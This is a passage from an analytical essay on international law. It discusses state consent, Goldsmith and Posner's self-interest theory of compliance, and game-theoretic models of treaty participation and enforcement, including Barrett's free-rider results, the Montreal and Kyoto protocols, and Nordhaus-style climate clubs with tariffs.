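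But a state can withdraw its consent when it expects to lose. In the 1990s, Canada was in a dispute with Spain and Portugal over their fleets' fishing for turbot in the North Atlantic. Pavel recounts that Canada removed disputes over its fishing enforcement there from the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, and two days later adopted a law allowing it to board Spanish and Portuguese vessels in international waters, which international law prohibited. Canada then seized a Spanish trawler and Spain sued, but in 1998 the court held that it had no jurisdiction. Canada might well have ignored a ruling against it, so Lister's point about effectiveness stands. But it is hard to see how Canada's withdrawing its consent beforehand made the result any more legitimate.

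The philosopher Joseph Raz raises a more general objection, that one can consent to do wrong. Two governments might agree to return refugees to a country that tortures them, but their agreement would not make it right. Besson, who cites Raz, accepts that consent can increase trust in the law and respect for it, but not that consent alone can justify the law's authority.

### Why lawmakers ask first

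These moral arguments support consent in only some cases, yet states insist on it in almost all of them. A strategic explanation accounts for this better. A state that nobody can compel will probably not follow a rule it rejects. Even if the Ottawa Convention had been declared binding on Russia without its consent, Russia would probably have kept laying mines in Ukraine. Lawmakers who want states to follow a rule therefore have good reason to seek those states' consent first.

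Guzman criticizes the consent requirement but acknowledges that it reduces the number of broken rules by limiting the law to rules that states have accepted. When every affected state has to agree, each must at least prefer the new rule to the available alternatives.

Guzman doubts that high compliance is worth as much as it seems. A law requiring people to breathe would have perfect compliance but change nothing. The ban on war crimes is violated in almost every major war, but it is useful if it prevents some of them. So a rule that some states reject, and sometimes break, could still be better than no rule. Requiring consent also lets a single state block a change that would benefit most of the others, which is why Guzman wants international law to rely on consent less.

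A state's acceptance of an agreement is also only limited evidence that it will comply. When the two states that share a polluted sea sign their agreement, each shows that it prefers the payoff of 3 it gets if both clean up to the payoff of 1 it gets if neither does. But when deciding whether to comply, each chooses between that 3 and the 5 it would get by cheating while the other cooperates.

A government may sincerely want the treaty when it signs and still find, once it has to pay for the clean-up, that it would gain by leaving the work to its neighbour.

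TRIPS shows the same gap between agreeing and complying. Developing countries gained the World Trade Organization membership they wanted by consenting, but protecting foreign patents and copyrights was a further burden that most of them had never wanted. Guzman reports that compliance with TRIPS has been a major problem, and that states have also broken many of the environmental, human rights and investment agreements they accepted.

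## International law as the outcome of state interests

The poor compliance with TRIPS would not surprise Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, or Eric Posner. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), they try to explain why states make international law and when they comply with it, using only states' interests and power. The book laid the groundwork for Posner's later attack on global legalism.

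The book's central claim, as quoted in Hockett's hostile review, *The Limits of Their World* (2006), is that international law "emerges from states acting rationally to maximize their interests", given how much power each state has and what they believe other states want.

### What the theory assumes

Goldsmith and Posner treat each state as a single actor, much as economists treat a company. Their main reason is that international law mostly addresses states. The North American Free Trade Agreement, for instance, bound the United States and not President Clinton.

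Goldsmith and Posner define a state's interest as its preferences about outcomes, and they assume that these are the preferences of its leaders. They admit that this assumption is far from perfect, but they make it because leaders decide what the state does about international law. The theory does not specify what leaders want. They could want security, money or the welfare of foreigners, and their preferences can change with the circumstances.

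Goldsmith and Posner also assume that states are rational, meaning that states choose suitable means to their ends and rank outcomes consistently. A state that prefers a fishing treaty to no treaty, and no treaty to a naval clash, must also prefer the treaty to the clash. They use this assumption to organise their ideas and do not think that governments really deliberate this way.

The theory's most disputed assumption is that leaders may want almost anything except to comply with international law for its own sake. Goldsmith and Posner do not deny that some leaders want this, and they call it an empirical question that the book leaves open. They exclude the wish because most international lawyers took it for granted, and they wanted to see how much they could explain without it. They also think it explains very little, since a state's liking for obeying rules does not explain why it obeyed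 one rule but broke another the year before.

### Four patterns behind a rule

The theory starts with two states that have a stable division of something valuable, such as territory. Each state's capacities include its armed forces, economy, natural resources and the skills of its people. Then one state grows stronger and demands more. If both knew everything about each other and bargaining took no time or resources, they would move straight to a new division. In practice they bluff, bargain and sometimes fight first. Their behaviour then becomes steady again, and lawyers may call it custom. Goldsmith and Posner argue that this steady behaviour comes from one of four patterns, or a mixture of them.

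Several of Goldsmith and Posner's examples concern a rule of naval warfare called "free ships, free goods", which forbade a navy to seize enemy goods from a neutral ship unless they were contraband, such as weapons. No state broke the rule during the Spanish-American War of 1898. Goldsmith and Posner suggest that this may have been a coincidence of interest, in which each state does what suits it regardless of what the other does. Spain had a weak navy, and neutral ships carried few goods that anyone could seize, so the two sides had little to gain by breaking the rule.

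Coercion occurs when a powerful state makes another act against its wishes. During the Boer War, Britain at first observed the rule, then stretched it for a few months, and returned to strict observance when the United States and Germany threatened to retaliate. Hockett reads this as coercion, but the example is imperfect because Britain was hardly weak and fear of retaliation also keeps states cooperating.

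In cooperation, each state would gain by cheating but refrains because the other could retaliate. The immunity of ambassadors is the best example. A government might like to arrest a hostile state's ambassador, but its own ambassador in the other capital could be arrested in return. Both governments want to keep talking, and they can usually hurt each other about equally. Goldsmith and Posner find that these conditions were missing in the best-known violations. Hockett thinks this is probably their strongest study, but adds that diplomacy suits the theory unusually well because it is already an exchange between two states.

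In coordination, as in the example of the two radio frequencies, states mainly want to follow the same rule, whichever it is. A border can work like this if each side cares more about having a clear line than about exactly where it runs. Goldsmith and Posner illustrate coordination with standards for wireless communication, which come from treaties rather than custom.

The history of "free ships, free goods" gives the theory some support. The United States championed the rule for about seventy years, while it fought no major war, and then interpreted it selectively during its Civil War. A neutral trader gains from the rule and a state at war gains from evading it, so one could have predicted the change without knowing how American leaders felt about the law.

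Hockett asks why the United States stretched the rule when it could have ignored it. A sense of legal obligation would explain the restraint, but so would self-interest, since the United States expected to be neutral again one day and did not want to drive Britain into helping the South. However, such motives are easy to think of afterwards, which is a reason to be suspicious of the self-interest explanation.

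### When repetition makes cheating unprofitable

When every state is tempted to cheat, the theory depends on cooperation. The two states that share a polluted sea, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both cheat if they face the choice only once. Suppose instead that they face it every year, with no known end.

Suppose also that each state cleans up until the other cheats, and then never cleans up again. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Whether it deters cheating depends on how much each government values the future. Let *d* be the value today of one point received next year. If *d* is 0.6, a point received in two years is worth 0.36 today, and one point a year forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − *d*), or 2.5.

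A state that always cooperates receives 3 every year, worth 3/(1 − *d*). A state that cheats receives 5 this year and 1 in every later year, worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good if

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.5. Cooperation can last if each government values next year at least half as much as this year.

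Now suppose that waste is hard to trace, so a cheat enjoys two years at 5 before its neighbour responds. The condition becomes

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + 5*d* + *d*²/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d*² ≥ 0.5. The threshold rises to about 0.71. If the cheat enjoys four such years, it rises to about 0.84.

| Choice, when *d* is 0.6 | Total value |
|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 7.5 |
| **Cheat, with one year at 5** | 6.5 |
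| **Cheat, with two years at 5** | 8.9 |

A government with a *d* of 0.6 would therefore keep the agreement if its neighbour could spot cheating quickly and break it if the neighbour could not, even though it wants the same things in both cases.

*d* measures both a government's patience and how likely it thinks the arrangement is to last. A government that cares about next year as much as this one, but sees a 40 per cent chance that the arrangement will collapse anyway, also has a *d* of 0.6. Cooperation also requires an uncertain end date. If both states knew which year was the last, neither could punish cheating in that year, so both would cheat. Cooperation in the year before would then earn no reward, so both would cheat in that year too, and so on back to the first year.

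Even patient states may fail to cooperate. If each expects the other to cheat every year, neither gains by cleaning up alone, and both can remain at a payoff of 1 indefinitely. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but the two governments still have to settle on cooperating and on what counts as cheating. An agreement can help them do both.

The grim trigger also hurts the state that uses it. Once one state has cheated, both get 1 a year when they could get 3, so both would gain by forgiving the cheating and cooperating again. If a state expects to be forgiven, the threat does less to deter it from cheating. In earlier work on custom, Goldsmith and Posner similarly doubted that states would use a grim trigger to protect a fishery, because doing so would be collectively irrational.

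*The Customary International Law Game* (Norman and Trachtman 2005) discusses a milder punishment called penance. With the payoffs used here, the cheat cleans up for one year while its neighbour does not, and then both return to cooperation. The neighbour gets 5 during the penance, so it has no reason to waive it. The cheat gets 5 in the year it cheats and 0 in the next, instead of 3 in each, so it gains nothing by cheating if *d* is at least two-thirds. The cheat also has a reason to accept the penance if *d* is at least one-third, because refusing would bring 1 this year instead of 0 but would postpone the penance to a year in which it could have received 3.

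Penance requires more patience than the grim trigger, but its threat is more believable. Norman and Trachtman use much the same tools as Goldsmith and Posner but reach a more hopeful conclusion, that custom can sometimes independently affect what states do.

### Many states, two at a time

Goldsmith and Posner doubt that large groups of states can sustain this kind of cooperation. As a group grows, monitoring every member takes more resources, and the members are less likely to all understand the rules in the same way. They are also less likely to all be patient, expect the arrangement to continue, and gain enough from it to resist cheating.

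Yet states do make treaties with well over a hundred members. Goldsmith and Posner explain these treaties with what they call a two-step logic. States first negotiate common terms, which is largely a matter of coordination, and then cooperate, or fail to, in pairs. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations fits this account. Nearly every state belongs to it, and the common text saves each pair of states from writing its own rules. But if one government mistreats another's diplomats, it is usually the injured government that retaliates.

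Hockett objects that these difficulties might limit cooperation to three states, or ten, and that nothing in the argument shows the limit is two. This objection is logically correct. The difficulties get worse as the number of states grows, but Goldsmith and Posner do not calculate how quickly.

The two-step account is more convincing when a state can withhold the benefit from one partner at a time. A government can expel one country's diplomats or raise tariffs on one country's steel. For a public good such as a stable climate, states can complete the first step by agreeing on a text, but they cannot enforce it in pairs because no state can withhold the benefit from only one other. Goldsmith and Posner wrote in 2021 that they had been sceptical about using international law for major collective action problems and had thought it better suited to disputes between two states, such as those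 over borders.

### What they do not deny

Goldsmith and Posner deny claiming that international law does not exist or makes no difference, although many readers understood their book that way. In its second sentence, they call it misleading to say that international law is not really law. They also distinguish themselves from realist political scientists, many of whom give international law little or no importance.

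They hold that the wording of a rule matters a great deal because states need to know what they have agreed to do, and that international law can be effective and stable because a state that has started to cooperate often does best to continue. They deny only that a sense of legal duty is needed to explain this. They say their scepticism was aimed at international lawyers' claims about the law, and they accept that the book's tone probably misled people.

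The misreading is easier to understand in the case of custom, because if custom is just a name for what states already do out of self-interest, it is hard to see how it could change anything. Hockett compares custom, on their account, to a shadow. But even a self-interested pattern of behavior can depend on people knowing the rule. For example, a navy that knows what counts as contraband also knows which seizures will bring retaliation.

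Legal argument seems to pose another difficulty for the theory, because leaders would have little apparent reason to appeal to law if everyone knew that states cared only about power and self-interest. Goldsmith and Posner (2002), in *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations*, answer that such appeals can be useful even among states with no wish to obey. They may help a government deflect suspicion that it is hostile or that its political system is unstable, and they can help states settle on a common course. Goldsmith and Posner think the vocabulary of obligation, which people developed for disputes between individuals, serves these purposes well. Their argument explains why the use of legal language does not refute the theory, but it does not show that the people who use it are insincere.

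Goldsmith and Posner also claim that states have no moral duty to obey international law against their own interests. Their theory does not imply this. Even if people usually lie when it benefits them, it does not follow that doing so is morally permissible. Hockett worries that leaders who believed the theory would behave more selfishly and so make it true.

### Whose interest, and where it comes from

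The legal scholar Paul Berman objects that a state cannot have a single interest, because it consists of many officials with different political views and institutional loyalties. For example, three ministries might disagree about whether to join a treaty, join with reservations, or stay out.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreign ministry** | Join | Reservations | Stay out |
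| **Finance ministry** | Reservations | Stay out | Join |
| **Defence ministry** | Stay out | Join | Reservations |

Two of the three ministries prefer joining outright to joining with reservations. Two prefer joining with reservations to staying out, and two prefer staying out to joining outright. Each ministry ranks the options consistently, but majority voting among them produces a cycle, so the government as a whole lacks the consistent ranking that the theory requires.

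Goldsmith and Posner avoid circular reasoning by basing a state's interests on what its leaders want. This works when one person decides, but less well when a president negotiates a treaty and a legislature must approve it. It is hard to explain why the United States signed the High Seas Treaty without ratifying it with a theory that gives the country one set of preferences. This assumption probably weakens explanations of why states join treaties more than explanations of why they comply, because joining often depends on the divisions within a government that the assumption leaves out.

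Harold Koh also explains compliance by what happens within the state, arguing that officials who deal constantly with other states form habits of complying and come to believe in the rules. Goldsmith and Posner reply that there is little evidence for this, that compliance will not always be an agency's top priority, and that agencies may disagree about the same treaty. Hockett answers that Koh's theory does not require compliance to be the top priority every time. He also asks how a whole state can have one interest if, as they say, its agencies may disagree.

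Goldsmith and Posner's general defence is that every theory gives up some accuracy to explain more. Economists treat companies and households as single actors too. In 2021 the two wrote that they knew of no rival theory that explained as much from such simple premises, although they conceded that theories of this kind are hard to compare.

Berman's other objection concerns where interests come from. Most people obey domestic law because they have absorbed its rules, not because the police are watching. Berman argues that international law can work the same way, gradually changing what officials and citizens regard as right or as in their interest. Groups inside and outside government can also use it as leverage in policy arguments. Berman thinks the book's question of whether law can stop a state that has already decided what to do is a straw man, since hardly anyone believes law can do this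 by its own force. Other critics of the book's treatment of state interest included Oona Hathaway and Ariel Lavinbuk.

The theory can accommodate much of this. It does not specify what leaders want, so it can allow for the possibility that international law helped to form their wants. But that is a large concession, because if a treaty made in one decade changes what leaders want in the next, then law also explains the interests that the theory uses to explain law. Taking interests as given seems reasonable in a study of a single crisis, when leaders' aims are unlikely to change much, but it is harder to justify in a study that covers fifty years.

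"Interest" may also come to mean whatever a state turns out to have pursued. Goldsmith and Posner attribute the end of "free ships, free goods" in the First World War to changes in technology, stakes and interests, but Hockett objects that they do not identify which changes. In their chapter on human rights, Goldsmith and Posner accept that people may care about strangers abroad and that governments may act on this. Once interests include the welfare of strangers, the claim that states follow their interests rules out very little. Researchers can test it only if they first establish what a state wanted and then look at how it behaved, as they can with the United States before and during the Civil War.

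### Leaving out the wish to obey

The theory excludes the wish to obey international law from the start, so its successes cannot show that this wish is unimportant. Governments may protect ambassadors because they fear retaliation, because they believe the law requires it, or for both reasons, and they would behave the same way in each case. Separating the motives requires cases in which they would lead governments to act differently.

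Goldsmith and Posner can fairly reply that they left the question open. Their other defence, that a wish to comply does not explain when states comply, is weaker. Suppose the leaders of State A dislike breaking their word, and so lose 1 point when they first cheat. Cheating on a cooperating neighbour now yields 4 in the first year instead of 5. With immediate detection, the condition for cooperation becomes 3 ≥ 4 − 3*d*, and the threshold for *d* falls from 0.5 to about 0.33.

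If State A had a limited wish to comply, it would keep some agreements that a government without the wish would break, but it would still cheat if the temptation became large enough. Because the wish leads to these predictions, a theory could include it without becoming circular, though this does not show that any real government has the wish.

In *The New International Law Scholarship*, Goldsmith and Posner (2006) replied to their critics on several questions of method. As Opinio Juris' *Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner Respond* (2006) reports, they also argued that the critics had more in common with them than with traditional international lawyers. That is true of some critics, including Norman and Trachtman, who accept game theory but dispute what follows from it, and much less true of Berman, who rejects the starting assumptions.

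By 2021 they thought events had borne out their scepticism, citing the American blocking of the World Trade Organization's appeals body, Russia's annexation of Crimea, and China's rejection of a tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea. They acknowledged that the book had not predicted these developments, and claimed only that it helped to explain them. This supports their theory less than it may appear to, because a theory in which law holds while power and interests favour it, and gives way when they shift, could have explained the spread of international law in the 1990s just as easily.

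They also observed that international law scholarship had become much more statistical and had taken up economics and game theory. This shift shows that their methods were useful, but not that their conclusions were right. They themselves noted that the newer studies examine particular treaties and do not test general theories of international law.

### Why states use binding treaties

States often make agreements that are not legally binding. These can set out terms and make clear what each side expects, and a state that breaks one may still lose the other side's cooperation. If states keep agreements out of self-interest, making them legally binding seems to add nothing. Goldsmith and Posner recognised this as a puzzle for their own theory and offered three answers.

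Their first answer is that treaties usually need a legislature's consent, and seeking it reveals how much support an agreement has at home. A president who spends months winning votes for a treaty also shows other governments that the president takes it seriously. Hockett replies that states were making treaties long before most had independent legislatures, and that many legislatures still approve whatever the government wants, so other governments learn little from their votes.

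Treaties also come with standard rules of interpretation, set out in the Vienna Convention, so states that use treaties do not have to settle every detail themselves. Hockett thinks this explanation of why states choose treaties reverses the order of events, because states needed such rules only once they were already making binding commitments. But the rules could still be a reason to choose a treaty today, whatever their origin.

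The last answer is that states, by convention, treat a binding agreement as a more serious commitment than a non-binding one. Hockett's case is strongest here. He compares a treaty to a wedding, where saying "I do" shows that a couple is serious because the words create an obligation. The words would show nothing if everyone thought they created no obligation. Similarly, he argues, a treaty can signal seriousness only if governments already believe that treaties bind them, which brings back the sense of duty that the theory left out.

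He goes too far in claiming that only obligation, or something like an exchange of hostages, can distinguish a commitment from an announcement. A difficult ratification procedure can also do so. If ratifying takes a year and uses up political favours, a government that plans to cheat has less reason to go through with it. This helps explain treaty commitments by democracies in which ratification is difficult, but not why a dictator who can ratify by decree would bother with a treaty, or why anyone would give the dictator's promise more weight afterwards.

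Goldsmith and Posner doubted in 2021 that their three answers were complete. They also pointed out that states had moved towards non-binding commitments, including the nuclear deal with Iran and parts of the Paris Agreement on climate change. They saw this as a problem for lawyers who think that states comply because of legal obligation. But governments may choose non-binding commitments because they take binding ones seriously and do not want to be held to them. Governments may also want to avoid a vote in the legislature, which would fit Goldsmith and Posner's account better.

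## Free riding on treaties: who joins and who stays out

The choice between binding and non-binding terms matters only to states that take part in an agreement at all.

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997), Scott Barrett worked out how many states would join a treaty to provide a public good if each were free to stay out. He looked for self-enforcing agreements, which no state gains by leaving or breaking, given how the others would respond. His main result is that full cooperation is easiest to sustain when states gain least from it.

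### Five states and a treaty

Suppose that several identical states each decide whether to contribute to a public good, for instance by cutting emissions. If *z* of them contribute, each non-contributor gets *bz* and each contributor gets *dz* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of contributing. (Here *d* is a payoff, not the value of the future as in the previous section.) Barrett assumes that *c* is larger than *d*, so no state gains by contributing alone. He also assumes that a state does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, and that each contribution raises the total payoff for all states. These assumptions make the game a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

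In one of his examples there are five states, *b* and *d* are both 3, and *c* is 4.

| States contributing | Each contributor gets | Each other state gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | −1 | 3 | 11 |
| **2** | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| **3** | 5 | 9 | 33 |
| **4** | 8 | 12 | 44 |
| **5** | 11 | – | 55 |

A contributor could always get 1 more by stopping. When all five contribute, for example, each gets 11, but a state that stopped would get 12.

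Suppose the states can now make a treaty, and each decides independently whether to join. The members then choose together whatever gives them the highest joint payoff, while the outsiders choose for themselves and so contribute nothing. Barrett assumes for now that members always comply, so that he can study the decision to join separately.

A treaty with one member achieves nothing, because the member would get −1 by contributing. Two members would contribute, since each would then get 2 instead of 0, and so would larger groups. Every state can foresee this when it decides whether to join.

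If one state has joined, a second can raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by joining. If two have joined, a third stays out, because it gets 6 outside the treaty and would get only 5 as a member. Neither member wants to leave, because the other would then stop contributing and the state that left would get 0. The treaty therefore settles at two members, which get 2 each, while the three outsiders get 6 each. Together the five states get 22 of a possible 55.

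In general, members contribute only if *dz* − *c* is above zero, so there must be more than *c*/*d* of them. Membership settles at the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*, which is 2 in this example because *c*/*d* is 4/3. At that size, the treaty collapses if any member leaves. Once the treaty has enough members, any other state does better by staying out.

The model does not determine which two states join. All five would rather be among the three that stay out, so each has a reason to wait and hope that others join. If they decide one after another, the first three stay out and leave the last two to join.

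### Most members where there is least to gain

Barrett contrasts this with a case in which *b* and *d* are both 1, *c* is 149 and there are 150 states. Here *c*/*d* is 149, so all 150 join. With only 149 members, each would spend 149 to receive 149 and have no reason to cooperate, so no state can free ride. But with all 150 cooperating, each spends 149 to receive 150, a gain of only 1.

Suppose instead that the 150 states had the payoffs of the five-state example. Full cooperation would be worth 446 to each of them. But *c*/*d* would still be 4/3, so only two would join, and the world would get just over 1 per cent of the gains from full cooperation.

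All *N* states join only if the other *N* − 1 would not find it worth cooperating after one left, which means that *d*(*N* − 1) − *c* is zero or less. The gain to each state from full cooperation, *dN* − *c*, is then at most *d*. So a treaty can keep every state in only if it is worth no more to each than a single state's contribution. If it is worth more, one state can leave because the others will keep cooperating without it.

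The gain from cooperation here means the improvement over what states would do without a treaty. It can be small even when a problem is very serious, if most states would deal with the problem on their own.

### Punishments that the others would rather waive

The grim trigger, which lets two patient states sustain cooperation, seems to work for five as well. If all of them stopped cooperating forever after one defection, the defector would give up 11 a year to get 12 once.

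As in the two-state case, though, all five would gain by forgiving the culprit and going back to 11. Barrett therefore looks for a punishment that the other states would still want to carry out after a state had cheated.

He considers one much like the penance described earlier, in which the cheat contributes alone for a year. Each punishing state gets *b* during that year. If they all forgave the cheat immediately, each would get *dN* − *c*, so they will carry out the punishment only if *b* is at least that large.

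| Number of states | Each gets by punishing | Each gets by forgiving |
|---|---|---|
| **2** (*b* = *d* = 3, *c* = 4) | 3 | 2 |
| **3** (same payoffs) | 3 | 5 |
| **5** (same payoffs) | 3 | 11 |
| **150** (*b* = *d* = 1, *c* = 149) | 1 | 1 |

Two states would punish each other for breaking the treaty, but a group of three would rather forgive a violation. The 150 states with little to gain are indifferent between punishing and forgiving, so their threat to punish is just credible.

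If only some of the five states punished a cheat, the others would prefer to forgive it. One state could deter cheating by ceasing to contribute, since a state that went on cheating would then get 9 instead of 11. But while the cheat did its penance, the punishing state would get 12 and the three that kept contributing would get only 8 each. Even if the four shared their payoffs, they would have 36 between them, compared with 44 if they forgave. Barrett proves that no lighter punishment of this kind can support full cooperation among more states than the punishment in the table can.

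When *b* equals *d*, as in these examples, the same number of states can cooperate fully in the repeated game as in the treaty game, even though members of the treaty always comply. A member that cheats can do no worse than contribute nothing, which is also what it would do outside the treaty, so a threat that stops it from leaving will also stop it from cheating. Barrett concludes that deterring free riders is a harder constraint than securing compliance, whether or not compliance requires sanctions, a question on which Abram and Antonia Chayes disagree with George Downs.

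This conclusion depends on every state being able to see what the others do. A state cannot hide that it has not ratified a treaty, but it may be able to hide a breach. If the other members do not notice that it has stopped contributing, they will not respond, so the threat that keeps it in the treaty will not stop it from breaching the terms. Barrett's ranking is therefore most convincing for treaties whose breaches are easy to detect.

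### Waiting for enough members

Many treaties, including the High Seas Treaty, take effect only after a set number of states ratify them. In the five-state example, such a minimum-participation clause could require two members, so that neither risked contributing alone and receiving a payoff of −1.

A clause that required all five states to ratify would lead them all to join if each believed the others would not go ahead without it. Each would then get 11 by joining and 0 by refusing. But if four ratified and the fifth refused, the four could still get 8 each by lowering the threshold or signing a new treaty among themselves, and the fifth would get 12. A state that expects the others to do this will refuse.

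Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their minimum participation clauses require, as the High Seas Treaty has. If a clause marked the point beyond which states no longer benefit from joining, membership would stop there. He infers that most of these clauses help states coordinate rather than deter free riding.

*A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) gives a more hopeful account of the four states left waiting for the fifth. In the model, states that fail to agree can negotiate again in the next round. If the four sign now, each gets 8 points a year from then on. If they wait a year and the fifth joins, each gets nothing this year and 11 points a year afterwards. Waiting is better if a point next year is worth more than 8/11 (about 0.73) of a point today. In that case the fifth state cannot free ride by holding out, because it only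 delays a treaty it will have to join anyway.

The four have no reason to relent, because they are not punishing anyone. But they must believe that the fifth will join next time. A treaty of two is also a stable outcome if everyone expects it, however patient the states are. The argument also weakens as the number of states grows. With 150 states and the same payoffs, one holdout reduces each member's payoff from 446 to 443, and the rest would wait a year only if a point next year were worth more than 99.3 per cent of a point today. They might still wait if the next round were only a few weeks away.

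Kováč and Schmidt also assume that the first long-term treaty ends the negotiations and that its members stay in. They argue that members would not want to leave, but this is because members' payoffs in the model never change. The five states that left the landmine convention did so because their circumstances had changed.

### When states choose how much to do

In Barrett's model a state either contributes or does not. Most other models let each state choose how far to cut its emissions, and the usual versions also produce small treaties. William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, finds that if countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable. If they differ only in size, they form pairs, the largest with the second largest and so on. He suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between China and the United States might have been such a pair.

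An example shows why the groups stay small. Suppose each unit of emissions cut is worth 1 to every state, and cutting *q* units costs a state *q*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. A state acting alone cuts one unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gains. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another, so two members cut two units each, three members cut three each, and so on.

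| State that joins | Extra cuts, its own and other members' | Extra cost to it | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second** | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Third** | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Fourth** | 6 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| **Fifth** | 8 | 12 | −4 |

The third state is indifferent, and the fourth would lose by joining. Each newcomer has to make deeper cuts than the last but gets only one extra unit from each partner in return.

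Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, show that the size of a stable treaty depends on how the cost of cutting emissions rises. If the cost of each further unit of cuts rises at a constant or increasing rate, a stable treaty has at most three members. If it rises at a decreasing rate, a treaty of any size can be stable. They argue that a decreasing rate is quite likely when a country can choose among several technologies, such as gas and solar power in place of coal.

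If costs in the example rose only a quarter as fast after the third unit, a fourth member's joining would lead its three partners to raise their cuts from three units each to seven. The new member would gain 12 extra units of cuts from them, compared with 3 under the original costs, and this would be just enough to make joining worthwhile.

*Stable International Environmental Agreements: Large Coalitions that Achieve Little* (2019), a reply, accepts the mathematics and works out what else it implies. When a fourth member joins, each member has to triple the cuts it makes beyond the one unit it would have cut anyway, from two to six. When a fifth joins, these extra cuts have to rise fivefold, to 30, and later members have to raise them by even larger factors. Since no country can cut more than it emits, members of any treaty that falls short of universal membership must be cutting very little.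 In one calculation with 100 countries and a stable treaty of 23, each member makes 4.8 × 10⁻⁶⁶ of the cuts that would be best for the world, which even for the largest emitter is far less than one molecule of carbon dioxide.

There are exceptions. A universal treaty can be both stable and effective if the cost curve has the right shape, and so can a smaller one if costs start to rise steeply again exactly where its membership settles. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* calls that coincidence unlikely. Karp and Simon refuted the claim that stable treaties must be small, but a large treaty achieves little if its members hardly do anything.

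States can also attract more members to a treaty by asking less of them. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) drops the assumption that members aim for the highest joint payoff. When a treaty lets each member give its partners' interests less weight than its own, more states join, but the treaty has less depth, meaning that it requires a smaller departure from what members would have done without it. In the paper's model, these looser treaties do more good overall than strict ones with few members. The paper compares them to the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own climate target.

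### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and nearly every country belongs to it. Some delegates proposed it as a model before the 1997 climate negotiations in Kyoto. Barrett thought this could work only if the payoffs for the two treaties were similar, which they were not.

By his account, the benefit of banning these chemicals was so large compared with the cost that each industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if nobody else did. Poorer countries had less reason to join, so richer parties paid towards the costs of poorer ones. Manufacturers could also move production to countries outside the treaty, so the protocol restricted trade in the chemicals between parties and non-parties.

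The trade restrictions also made it harder to stay out. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) describe how a state outside the protocol lost more trading partners as more states joined. Past a certain number of members, called the tipping point, every remaining state does better by joining. They cite a study by Ulrich Wagner that found the restrictions had this effect, with early members leading others to join.

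According to Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Kyoto Protocol required high-income countries to reduce emissions to 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Countries faced no penalty for staying out. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada later withdrew. Nordhaus blames the protocol's failure on free riding.

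One cannot tell from these two treaties how much the trade restrictions mattered. Kyoto lacked them, but it also required much more expensive action, which few governments would have taken alone. Montreal shows that almost all states will join a treaty when they benefit from it and outsiders lose trade, but the same restrictions might not have saved Kyoto.

### Climate clubs

Nordhaus proposes a climate club that uses trade to change countries' incentives to join. Each member would maintain a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, through a tax or tradable permits, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

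He estimates what the United States would gain or lose by joining if the other high-income countries were already members and the carbon price was 25 dollars a tonne. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | If it joins | If it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No tariff** | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| **4 per cent tariff** | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the advantage comes from the 36.7 billion dollars that the United States would gain from trade as a member by taxing imports from countries still outside. If everyone joined, that gain would disappear, and a member would stay only to avoid the tariff. This incentive is weaker but still real, since at a tariff of just 2 per cent the United States would lose about 10 billion dollars a year in trade as the only country outside.

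Nordhaus ran the model for 15 countries and regions with four carbon prices and eleven tariffs. No country or region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of 25 dollars a tonne, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation, and at 50 dollars a 5 per cent tariff achieved nearly all of them. At 100 dollars, even a 10 per cent tariff did not get every country and region to join. With moderate tariffs, a target of 100 dollars produced a lower average carbon price than a target of 50, because so many countries preferred to pay the tariff rather than join.

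Tariffs are a more credible threat than Barrett's punishments. A country that punishes a free rider by no longer cutting its own emissions harms itself and everyone else. But a small tariff usually benefits the country that imposes it, at the expense of the exporters, so club members would have no reason to waive it. Members can also aim it at one country at a time.

Nordhaus's proposal is vulnerable to retaliation. He assumes that outsiders will not respond with tariffs of their own, and he wants to amend trade law to forbid them from doing so. Barrett and Dannenberg answer that a promise not to retaliate is not credible, because a country facing tariffs has a strong incentive to impose some in return. The amendment would also need the consent of the countries it was meant to restrain, and they could refuse it for the same reasons they refuse to cut emissions.

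Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, allow outsiders to retaliate and still find that a club can work. If the European Union and the United States started one, every country would join at a carbon price of up to 53 dollars a tonne, and global emissions would fall by 18.6 per cent. With China as a third founder, the price could rise to 89 dollars and emissions would fall by 28 per cent, which is 68 per cent of the reduction that the best worldwide carbon tax would achieve. Taxing the carbon in imports without trying to make other countries join would achieve only 3.4 per cent of what ideal carbon pricing could.

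But their model shows only that three large economies could bring in the rest of the world once they had formed a club. It does not explain why those three would form one, which is a free-rider problem of its own. A country that joined to escape the tariffs would be consenting reluctantly, as developing countries did to TRIPS, but its consent would still be valid.

### Joining in the laboratory

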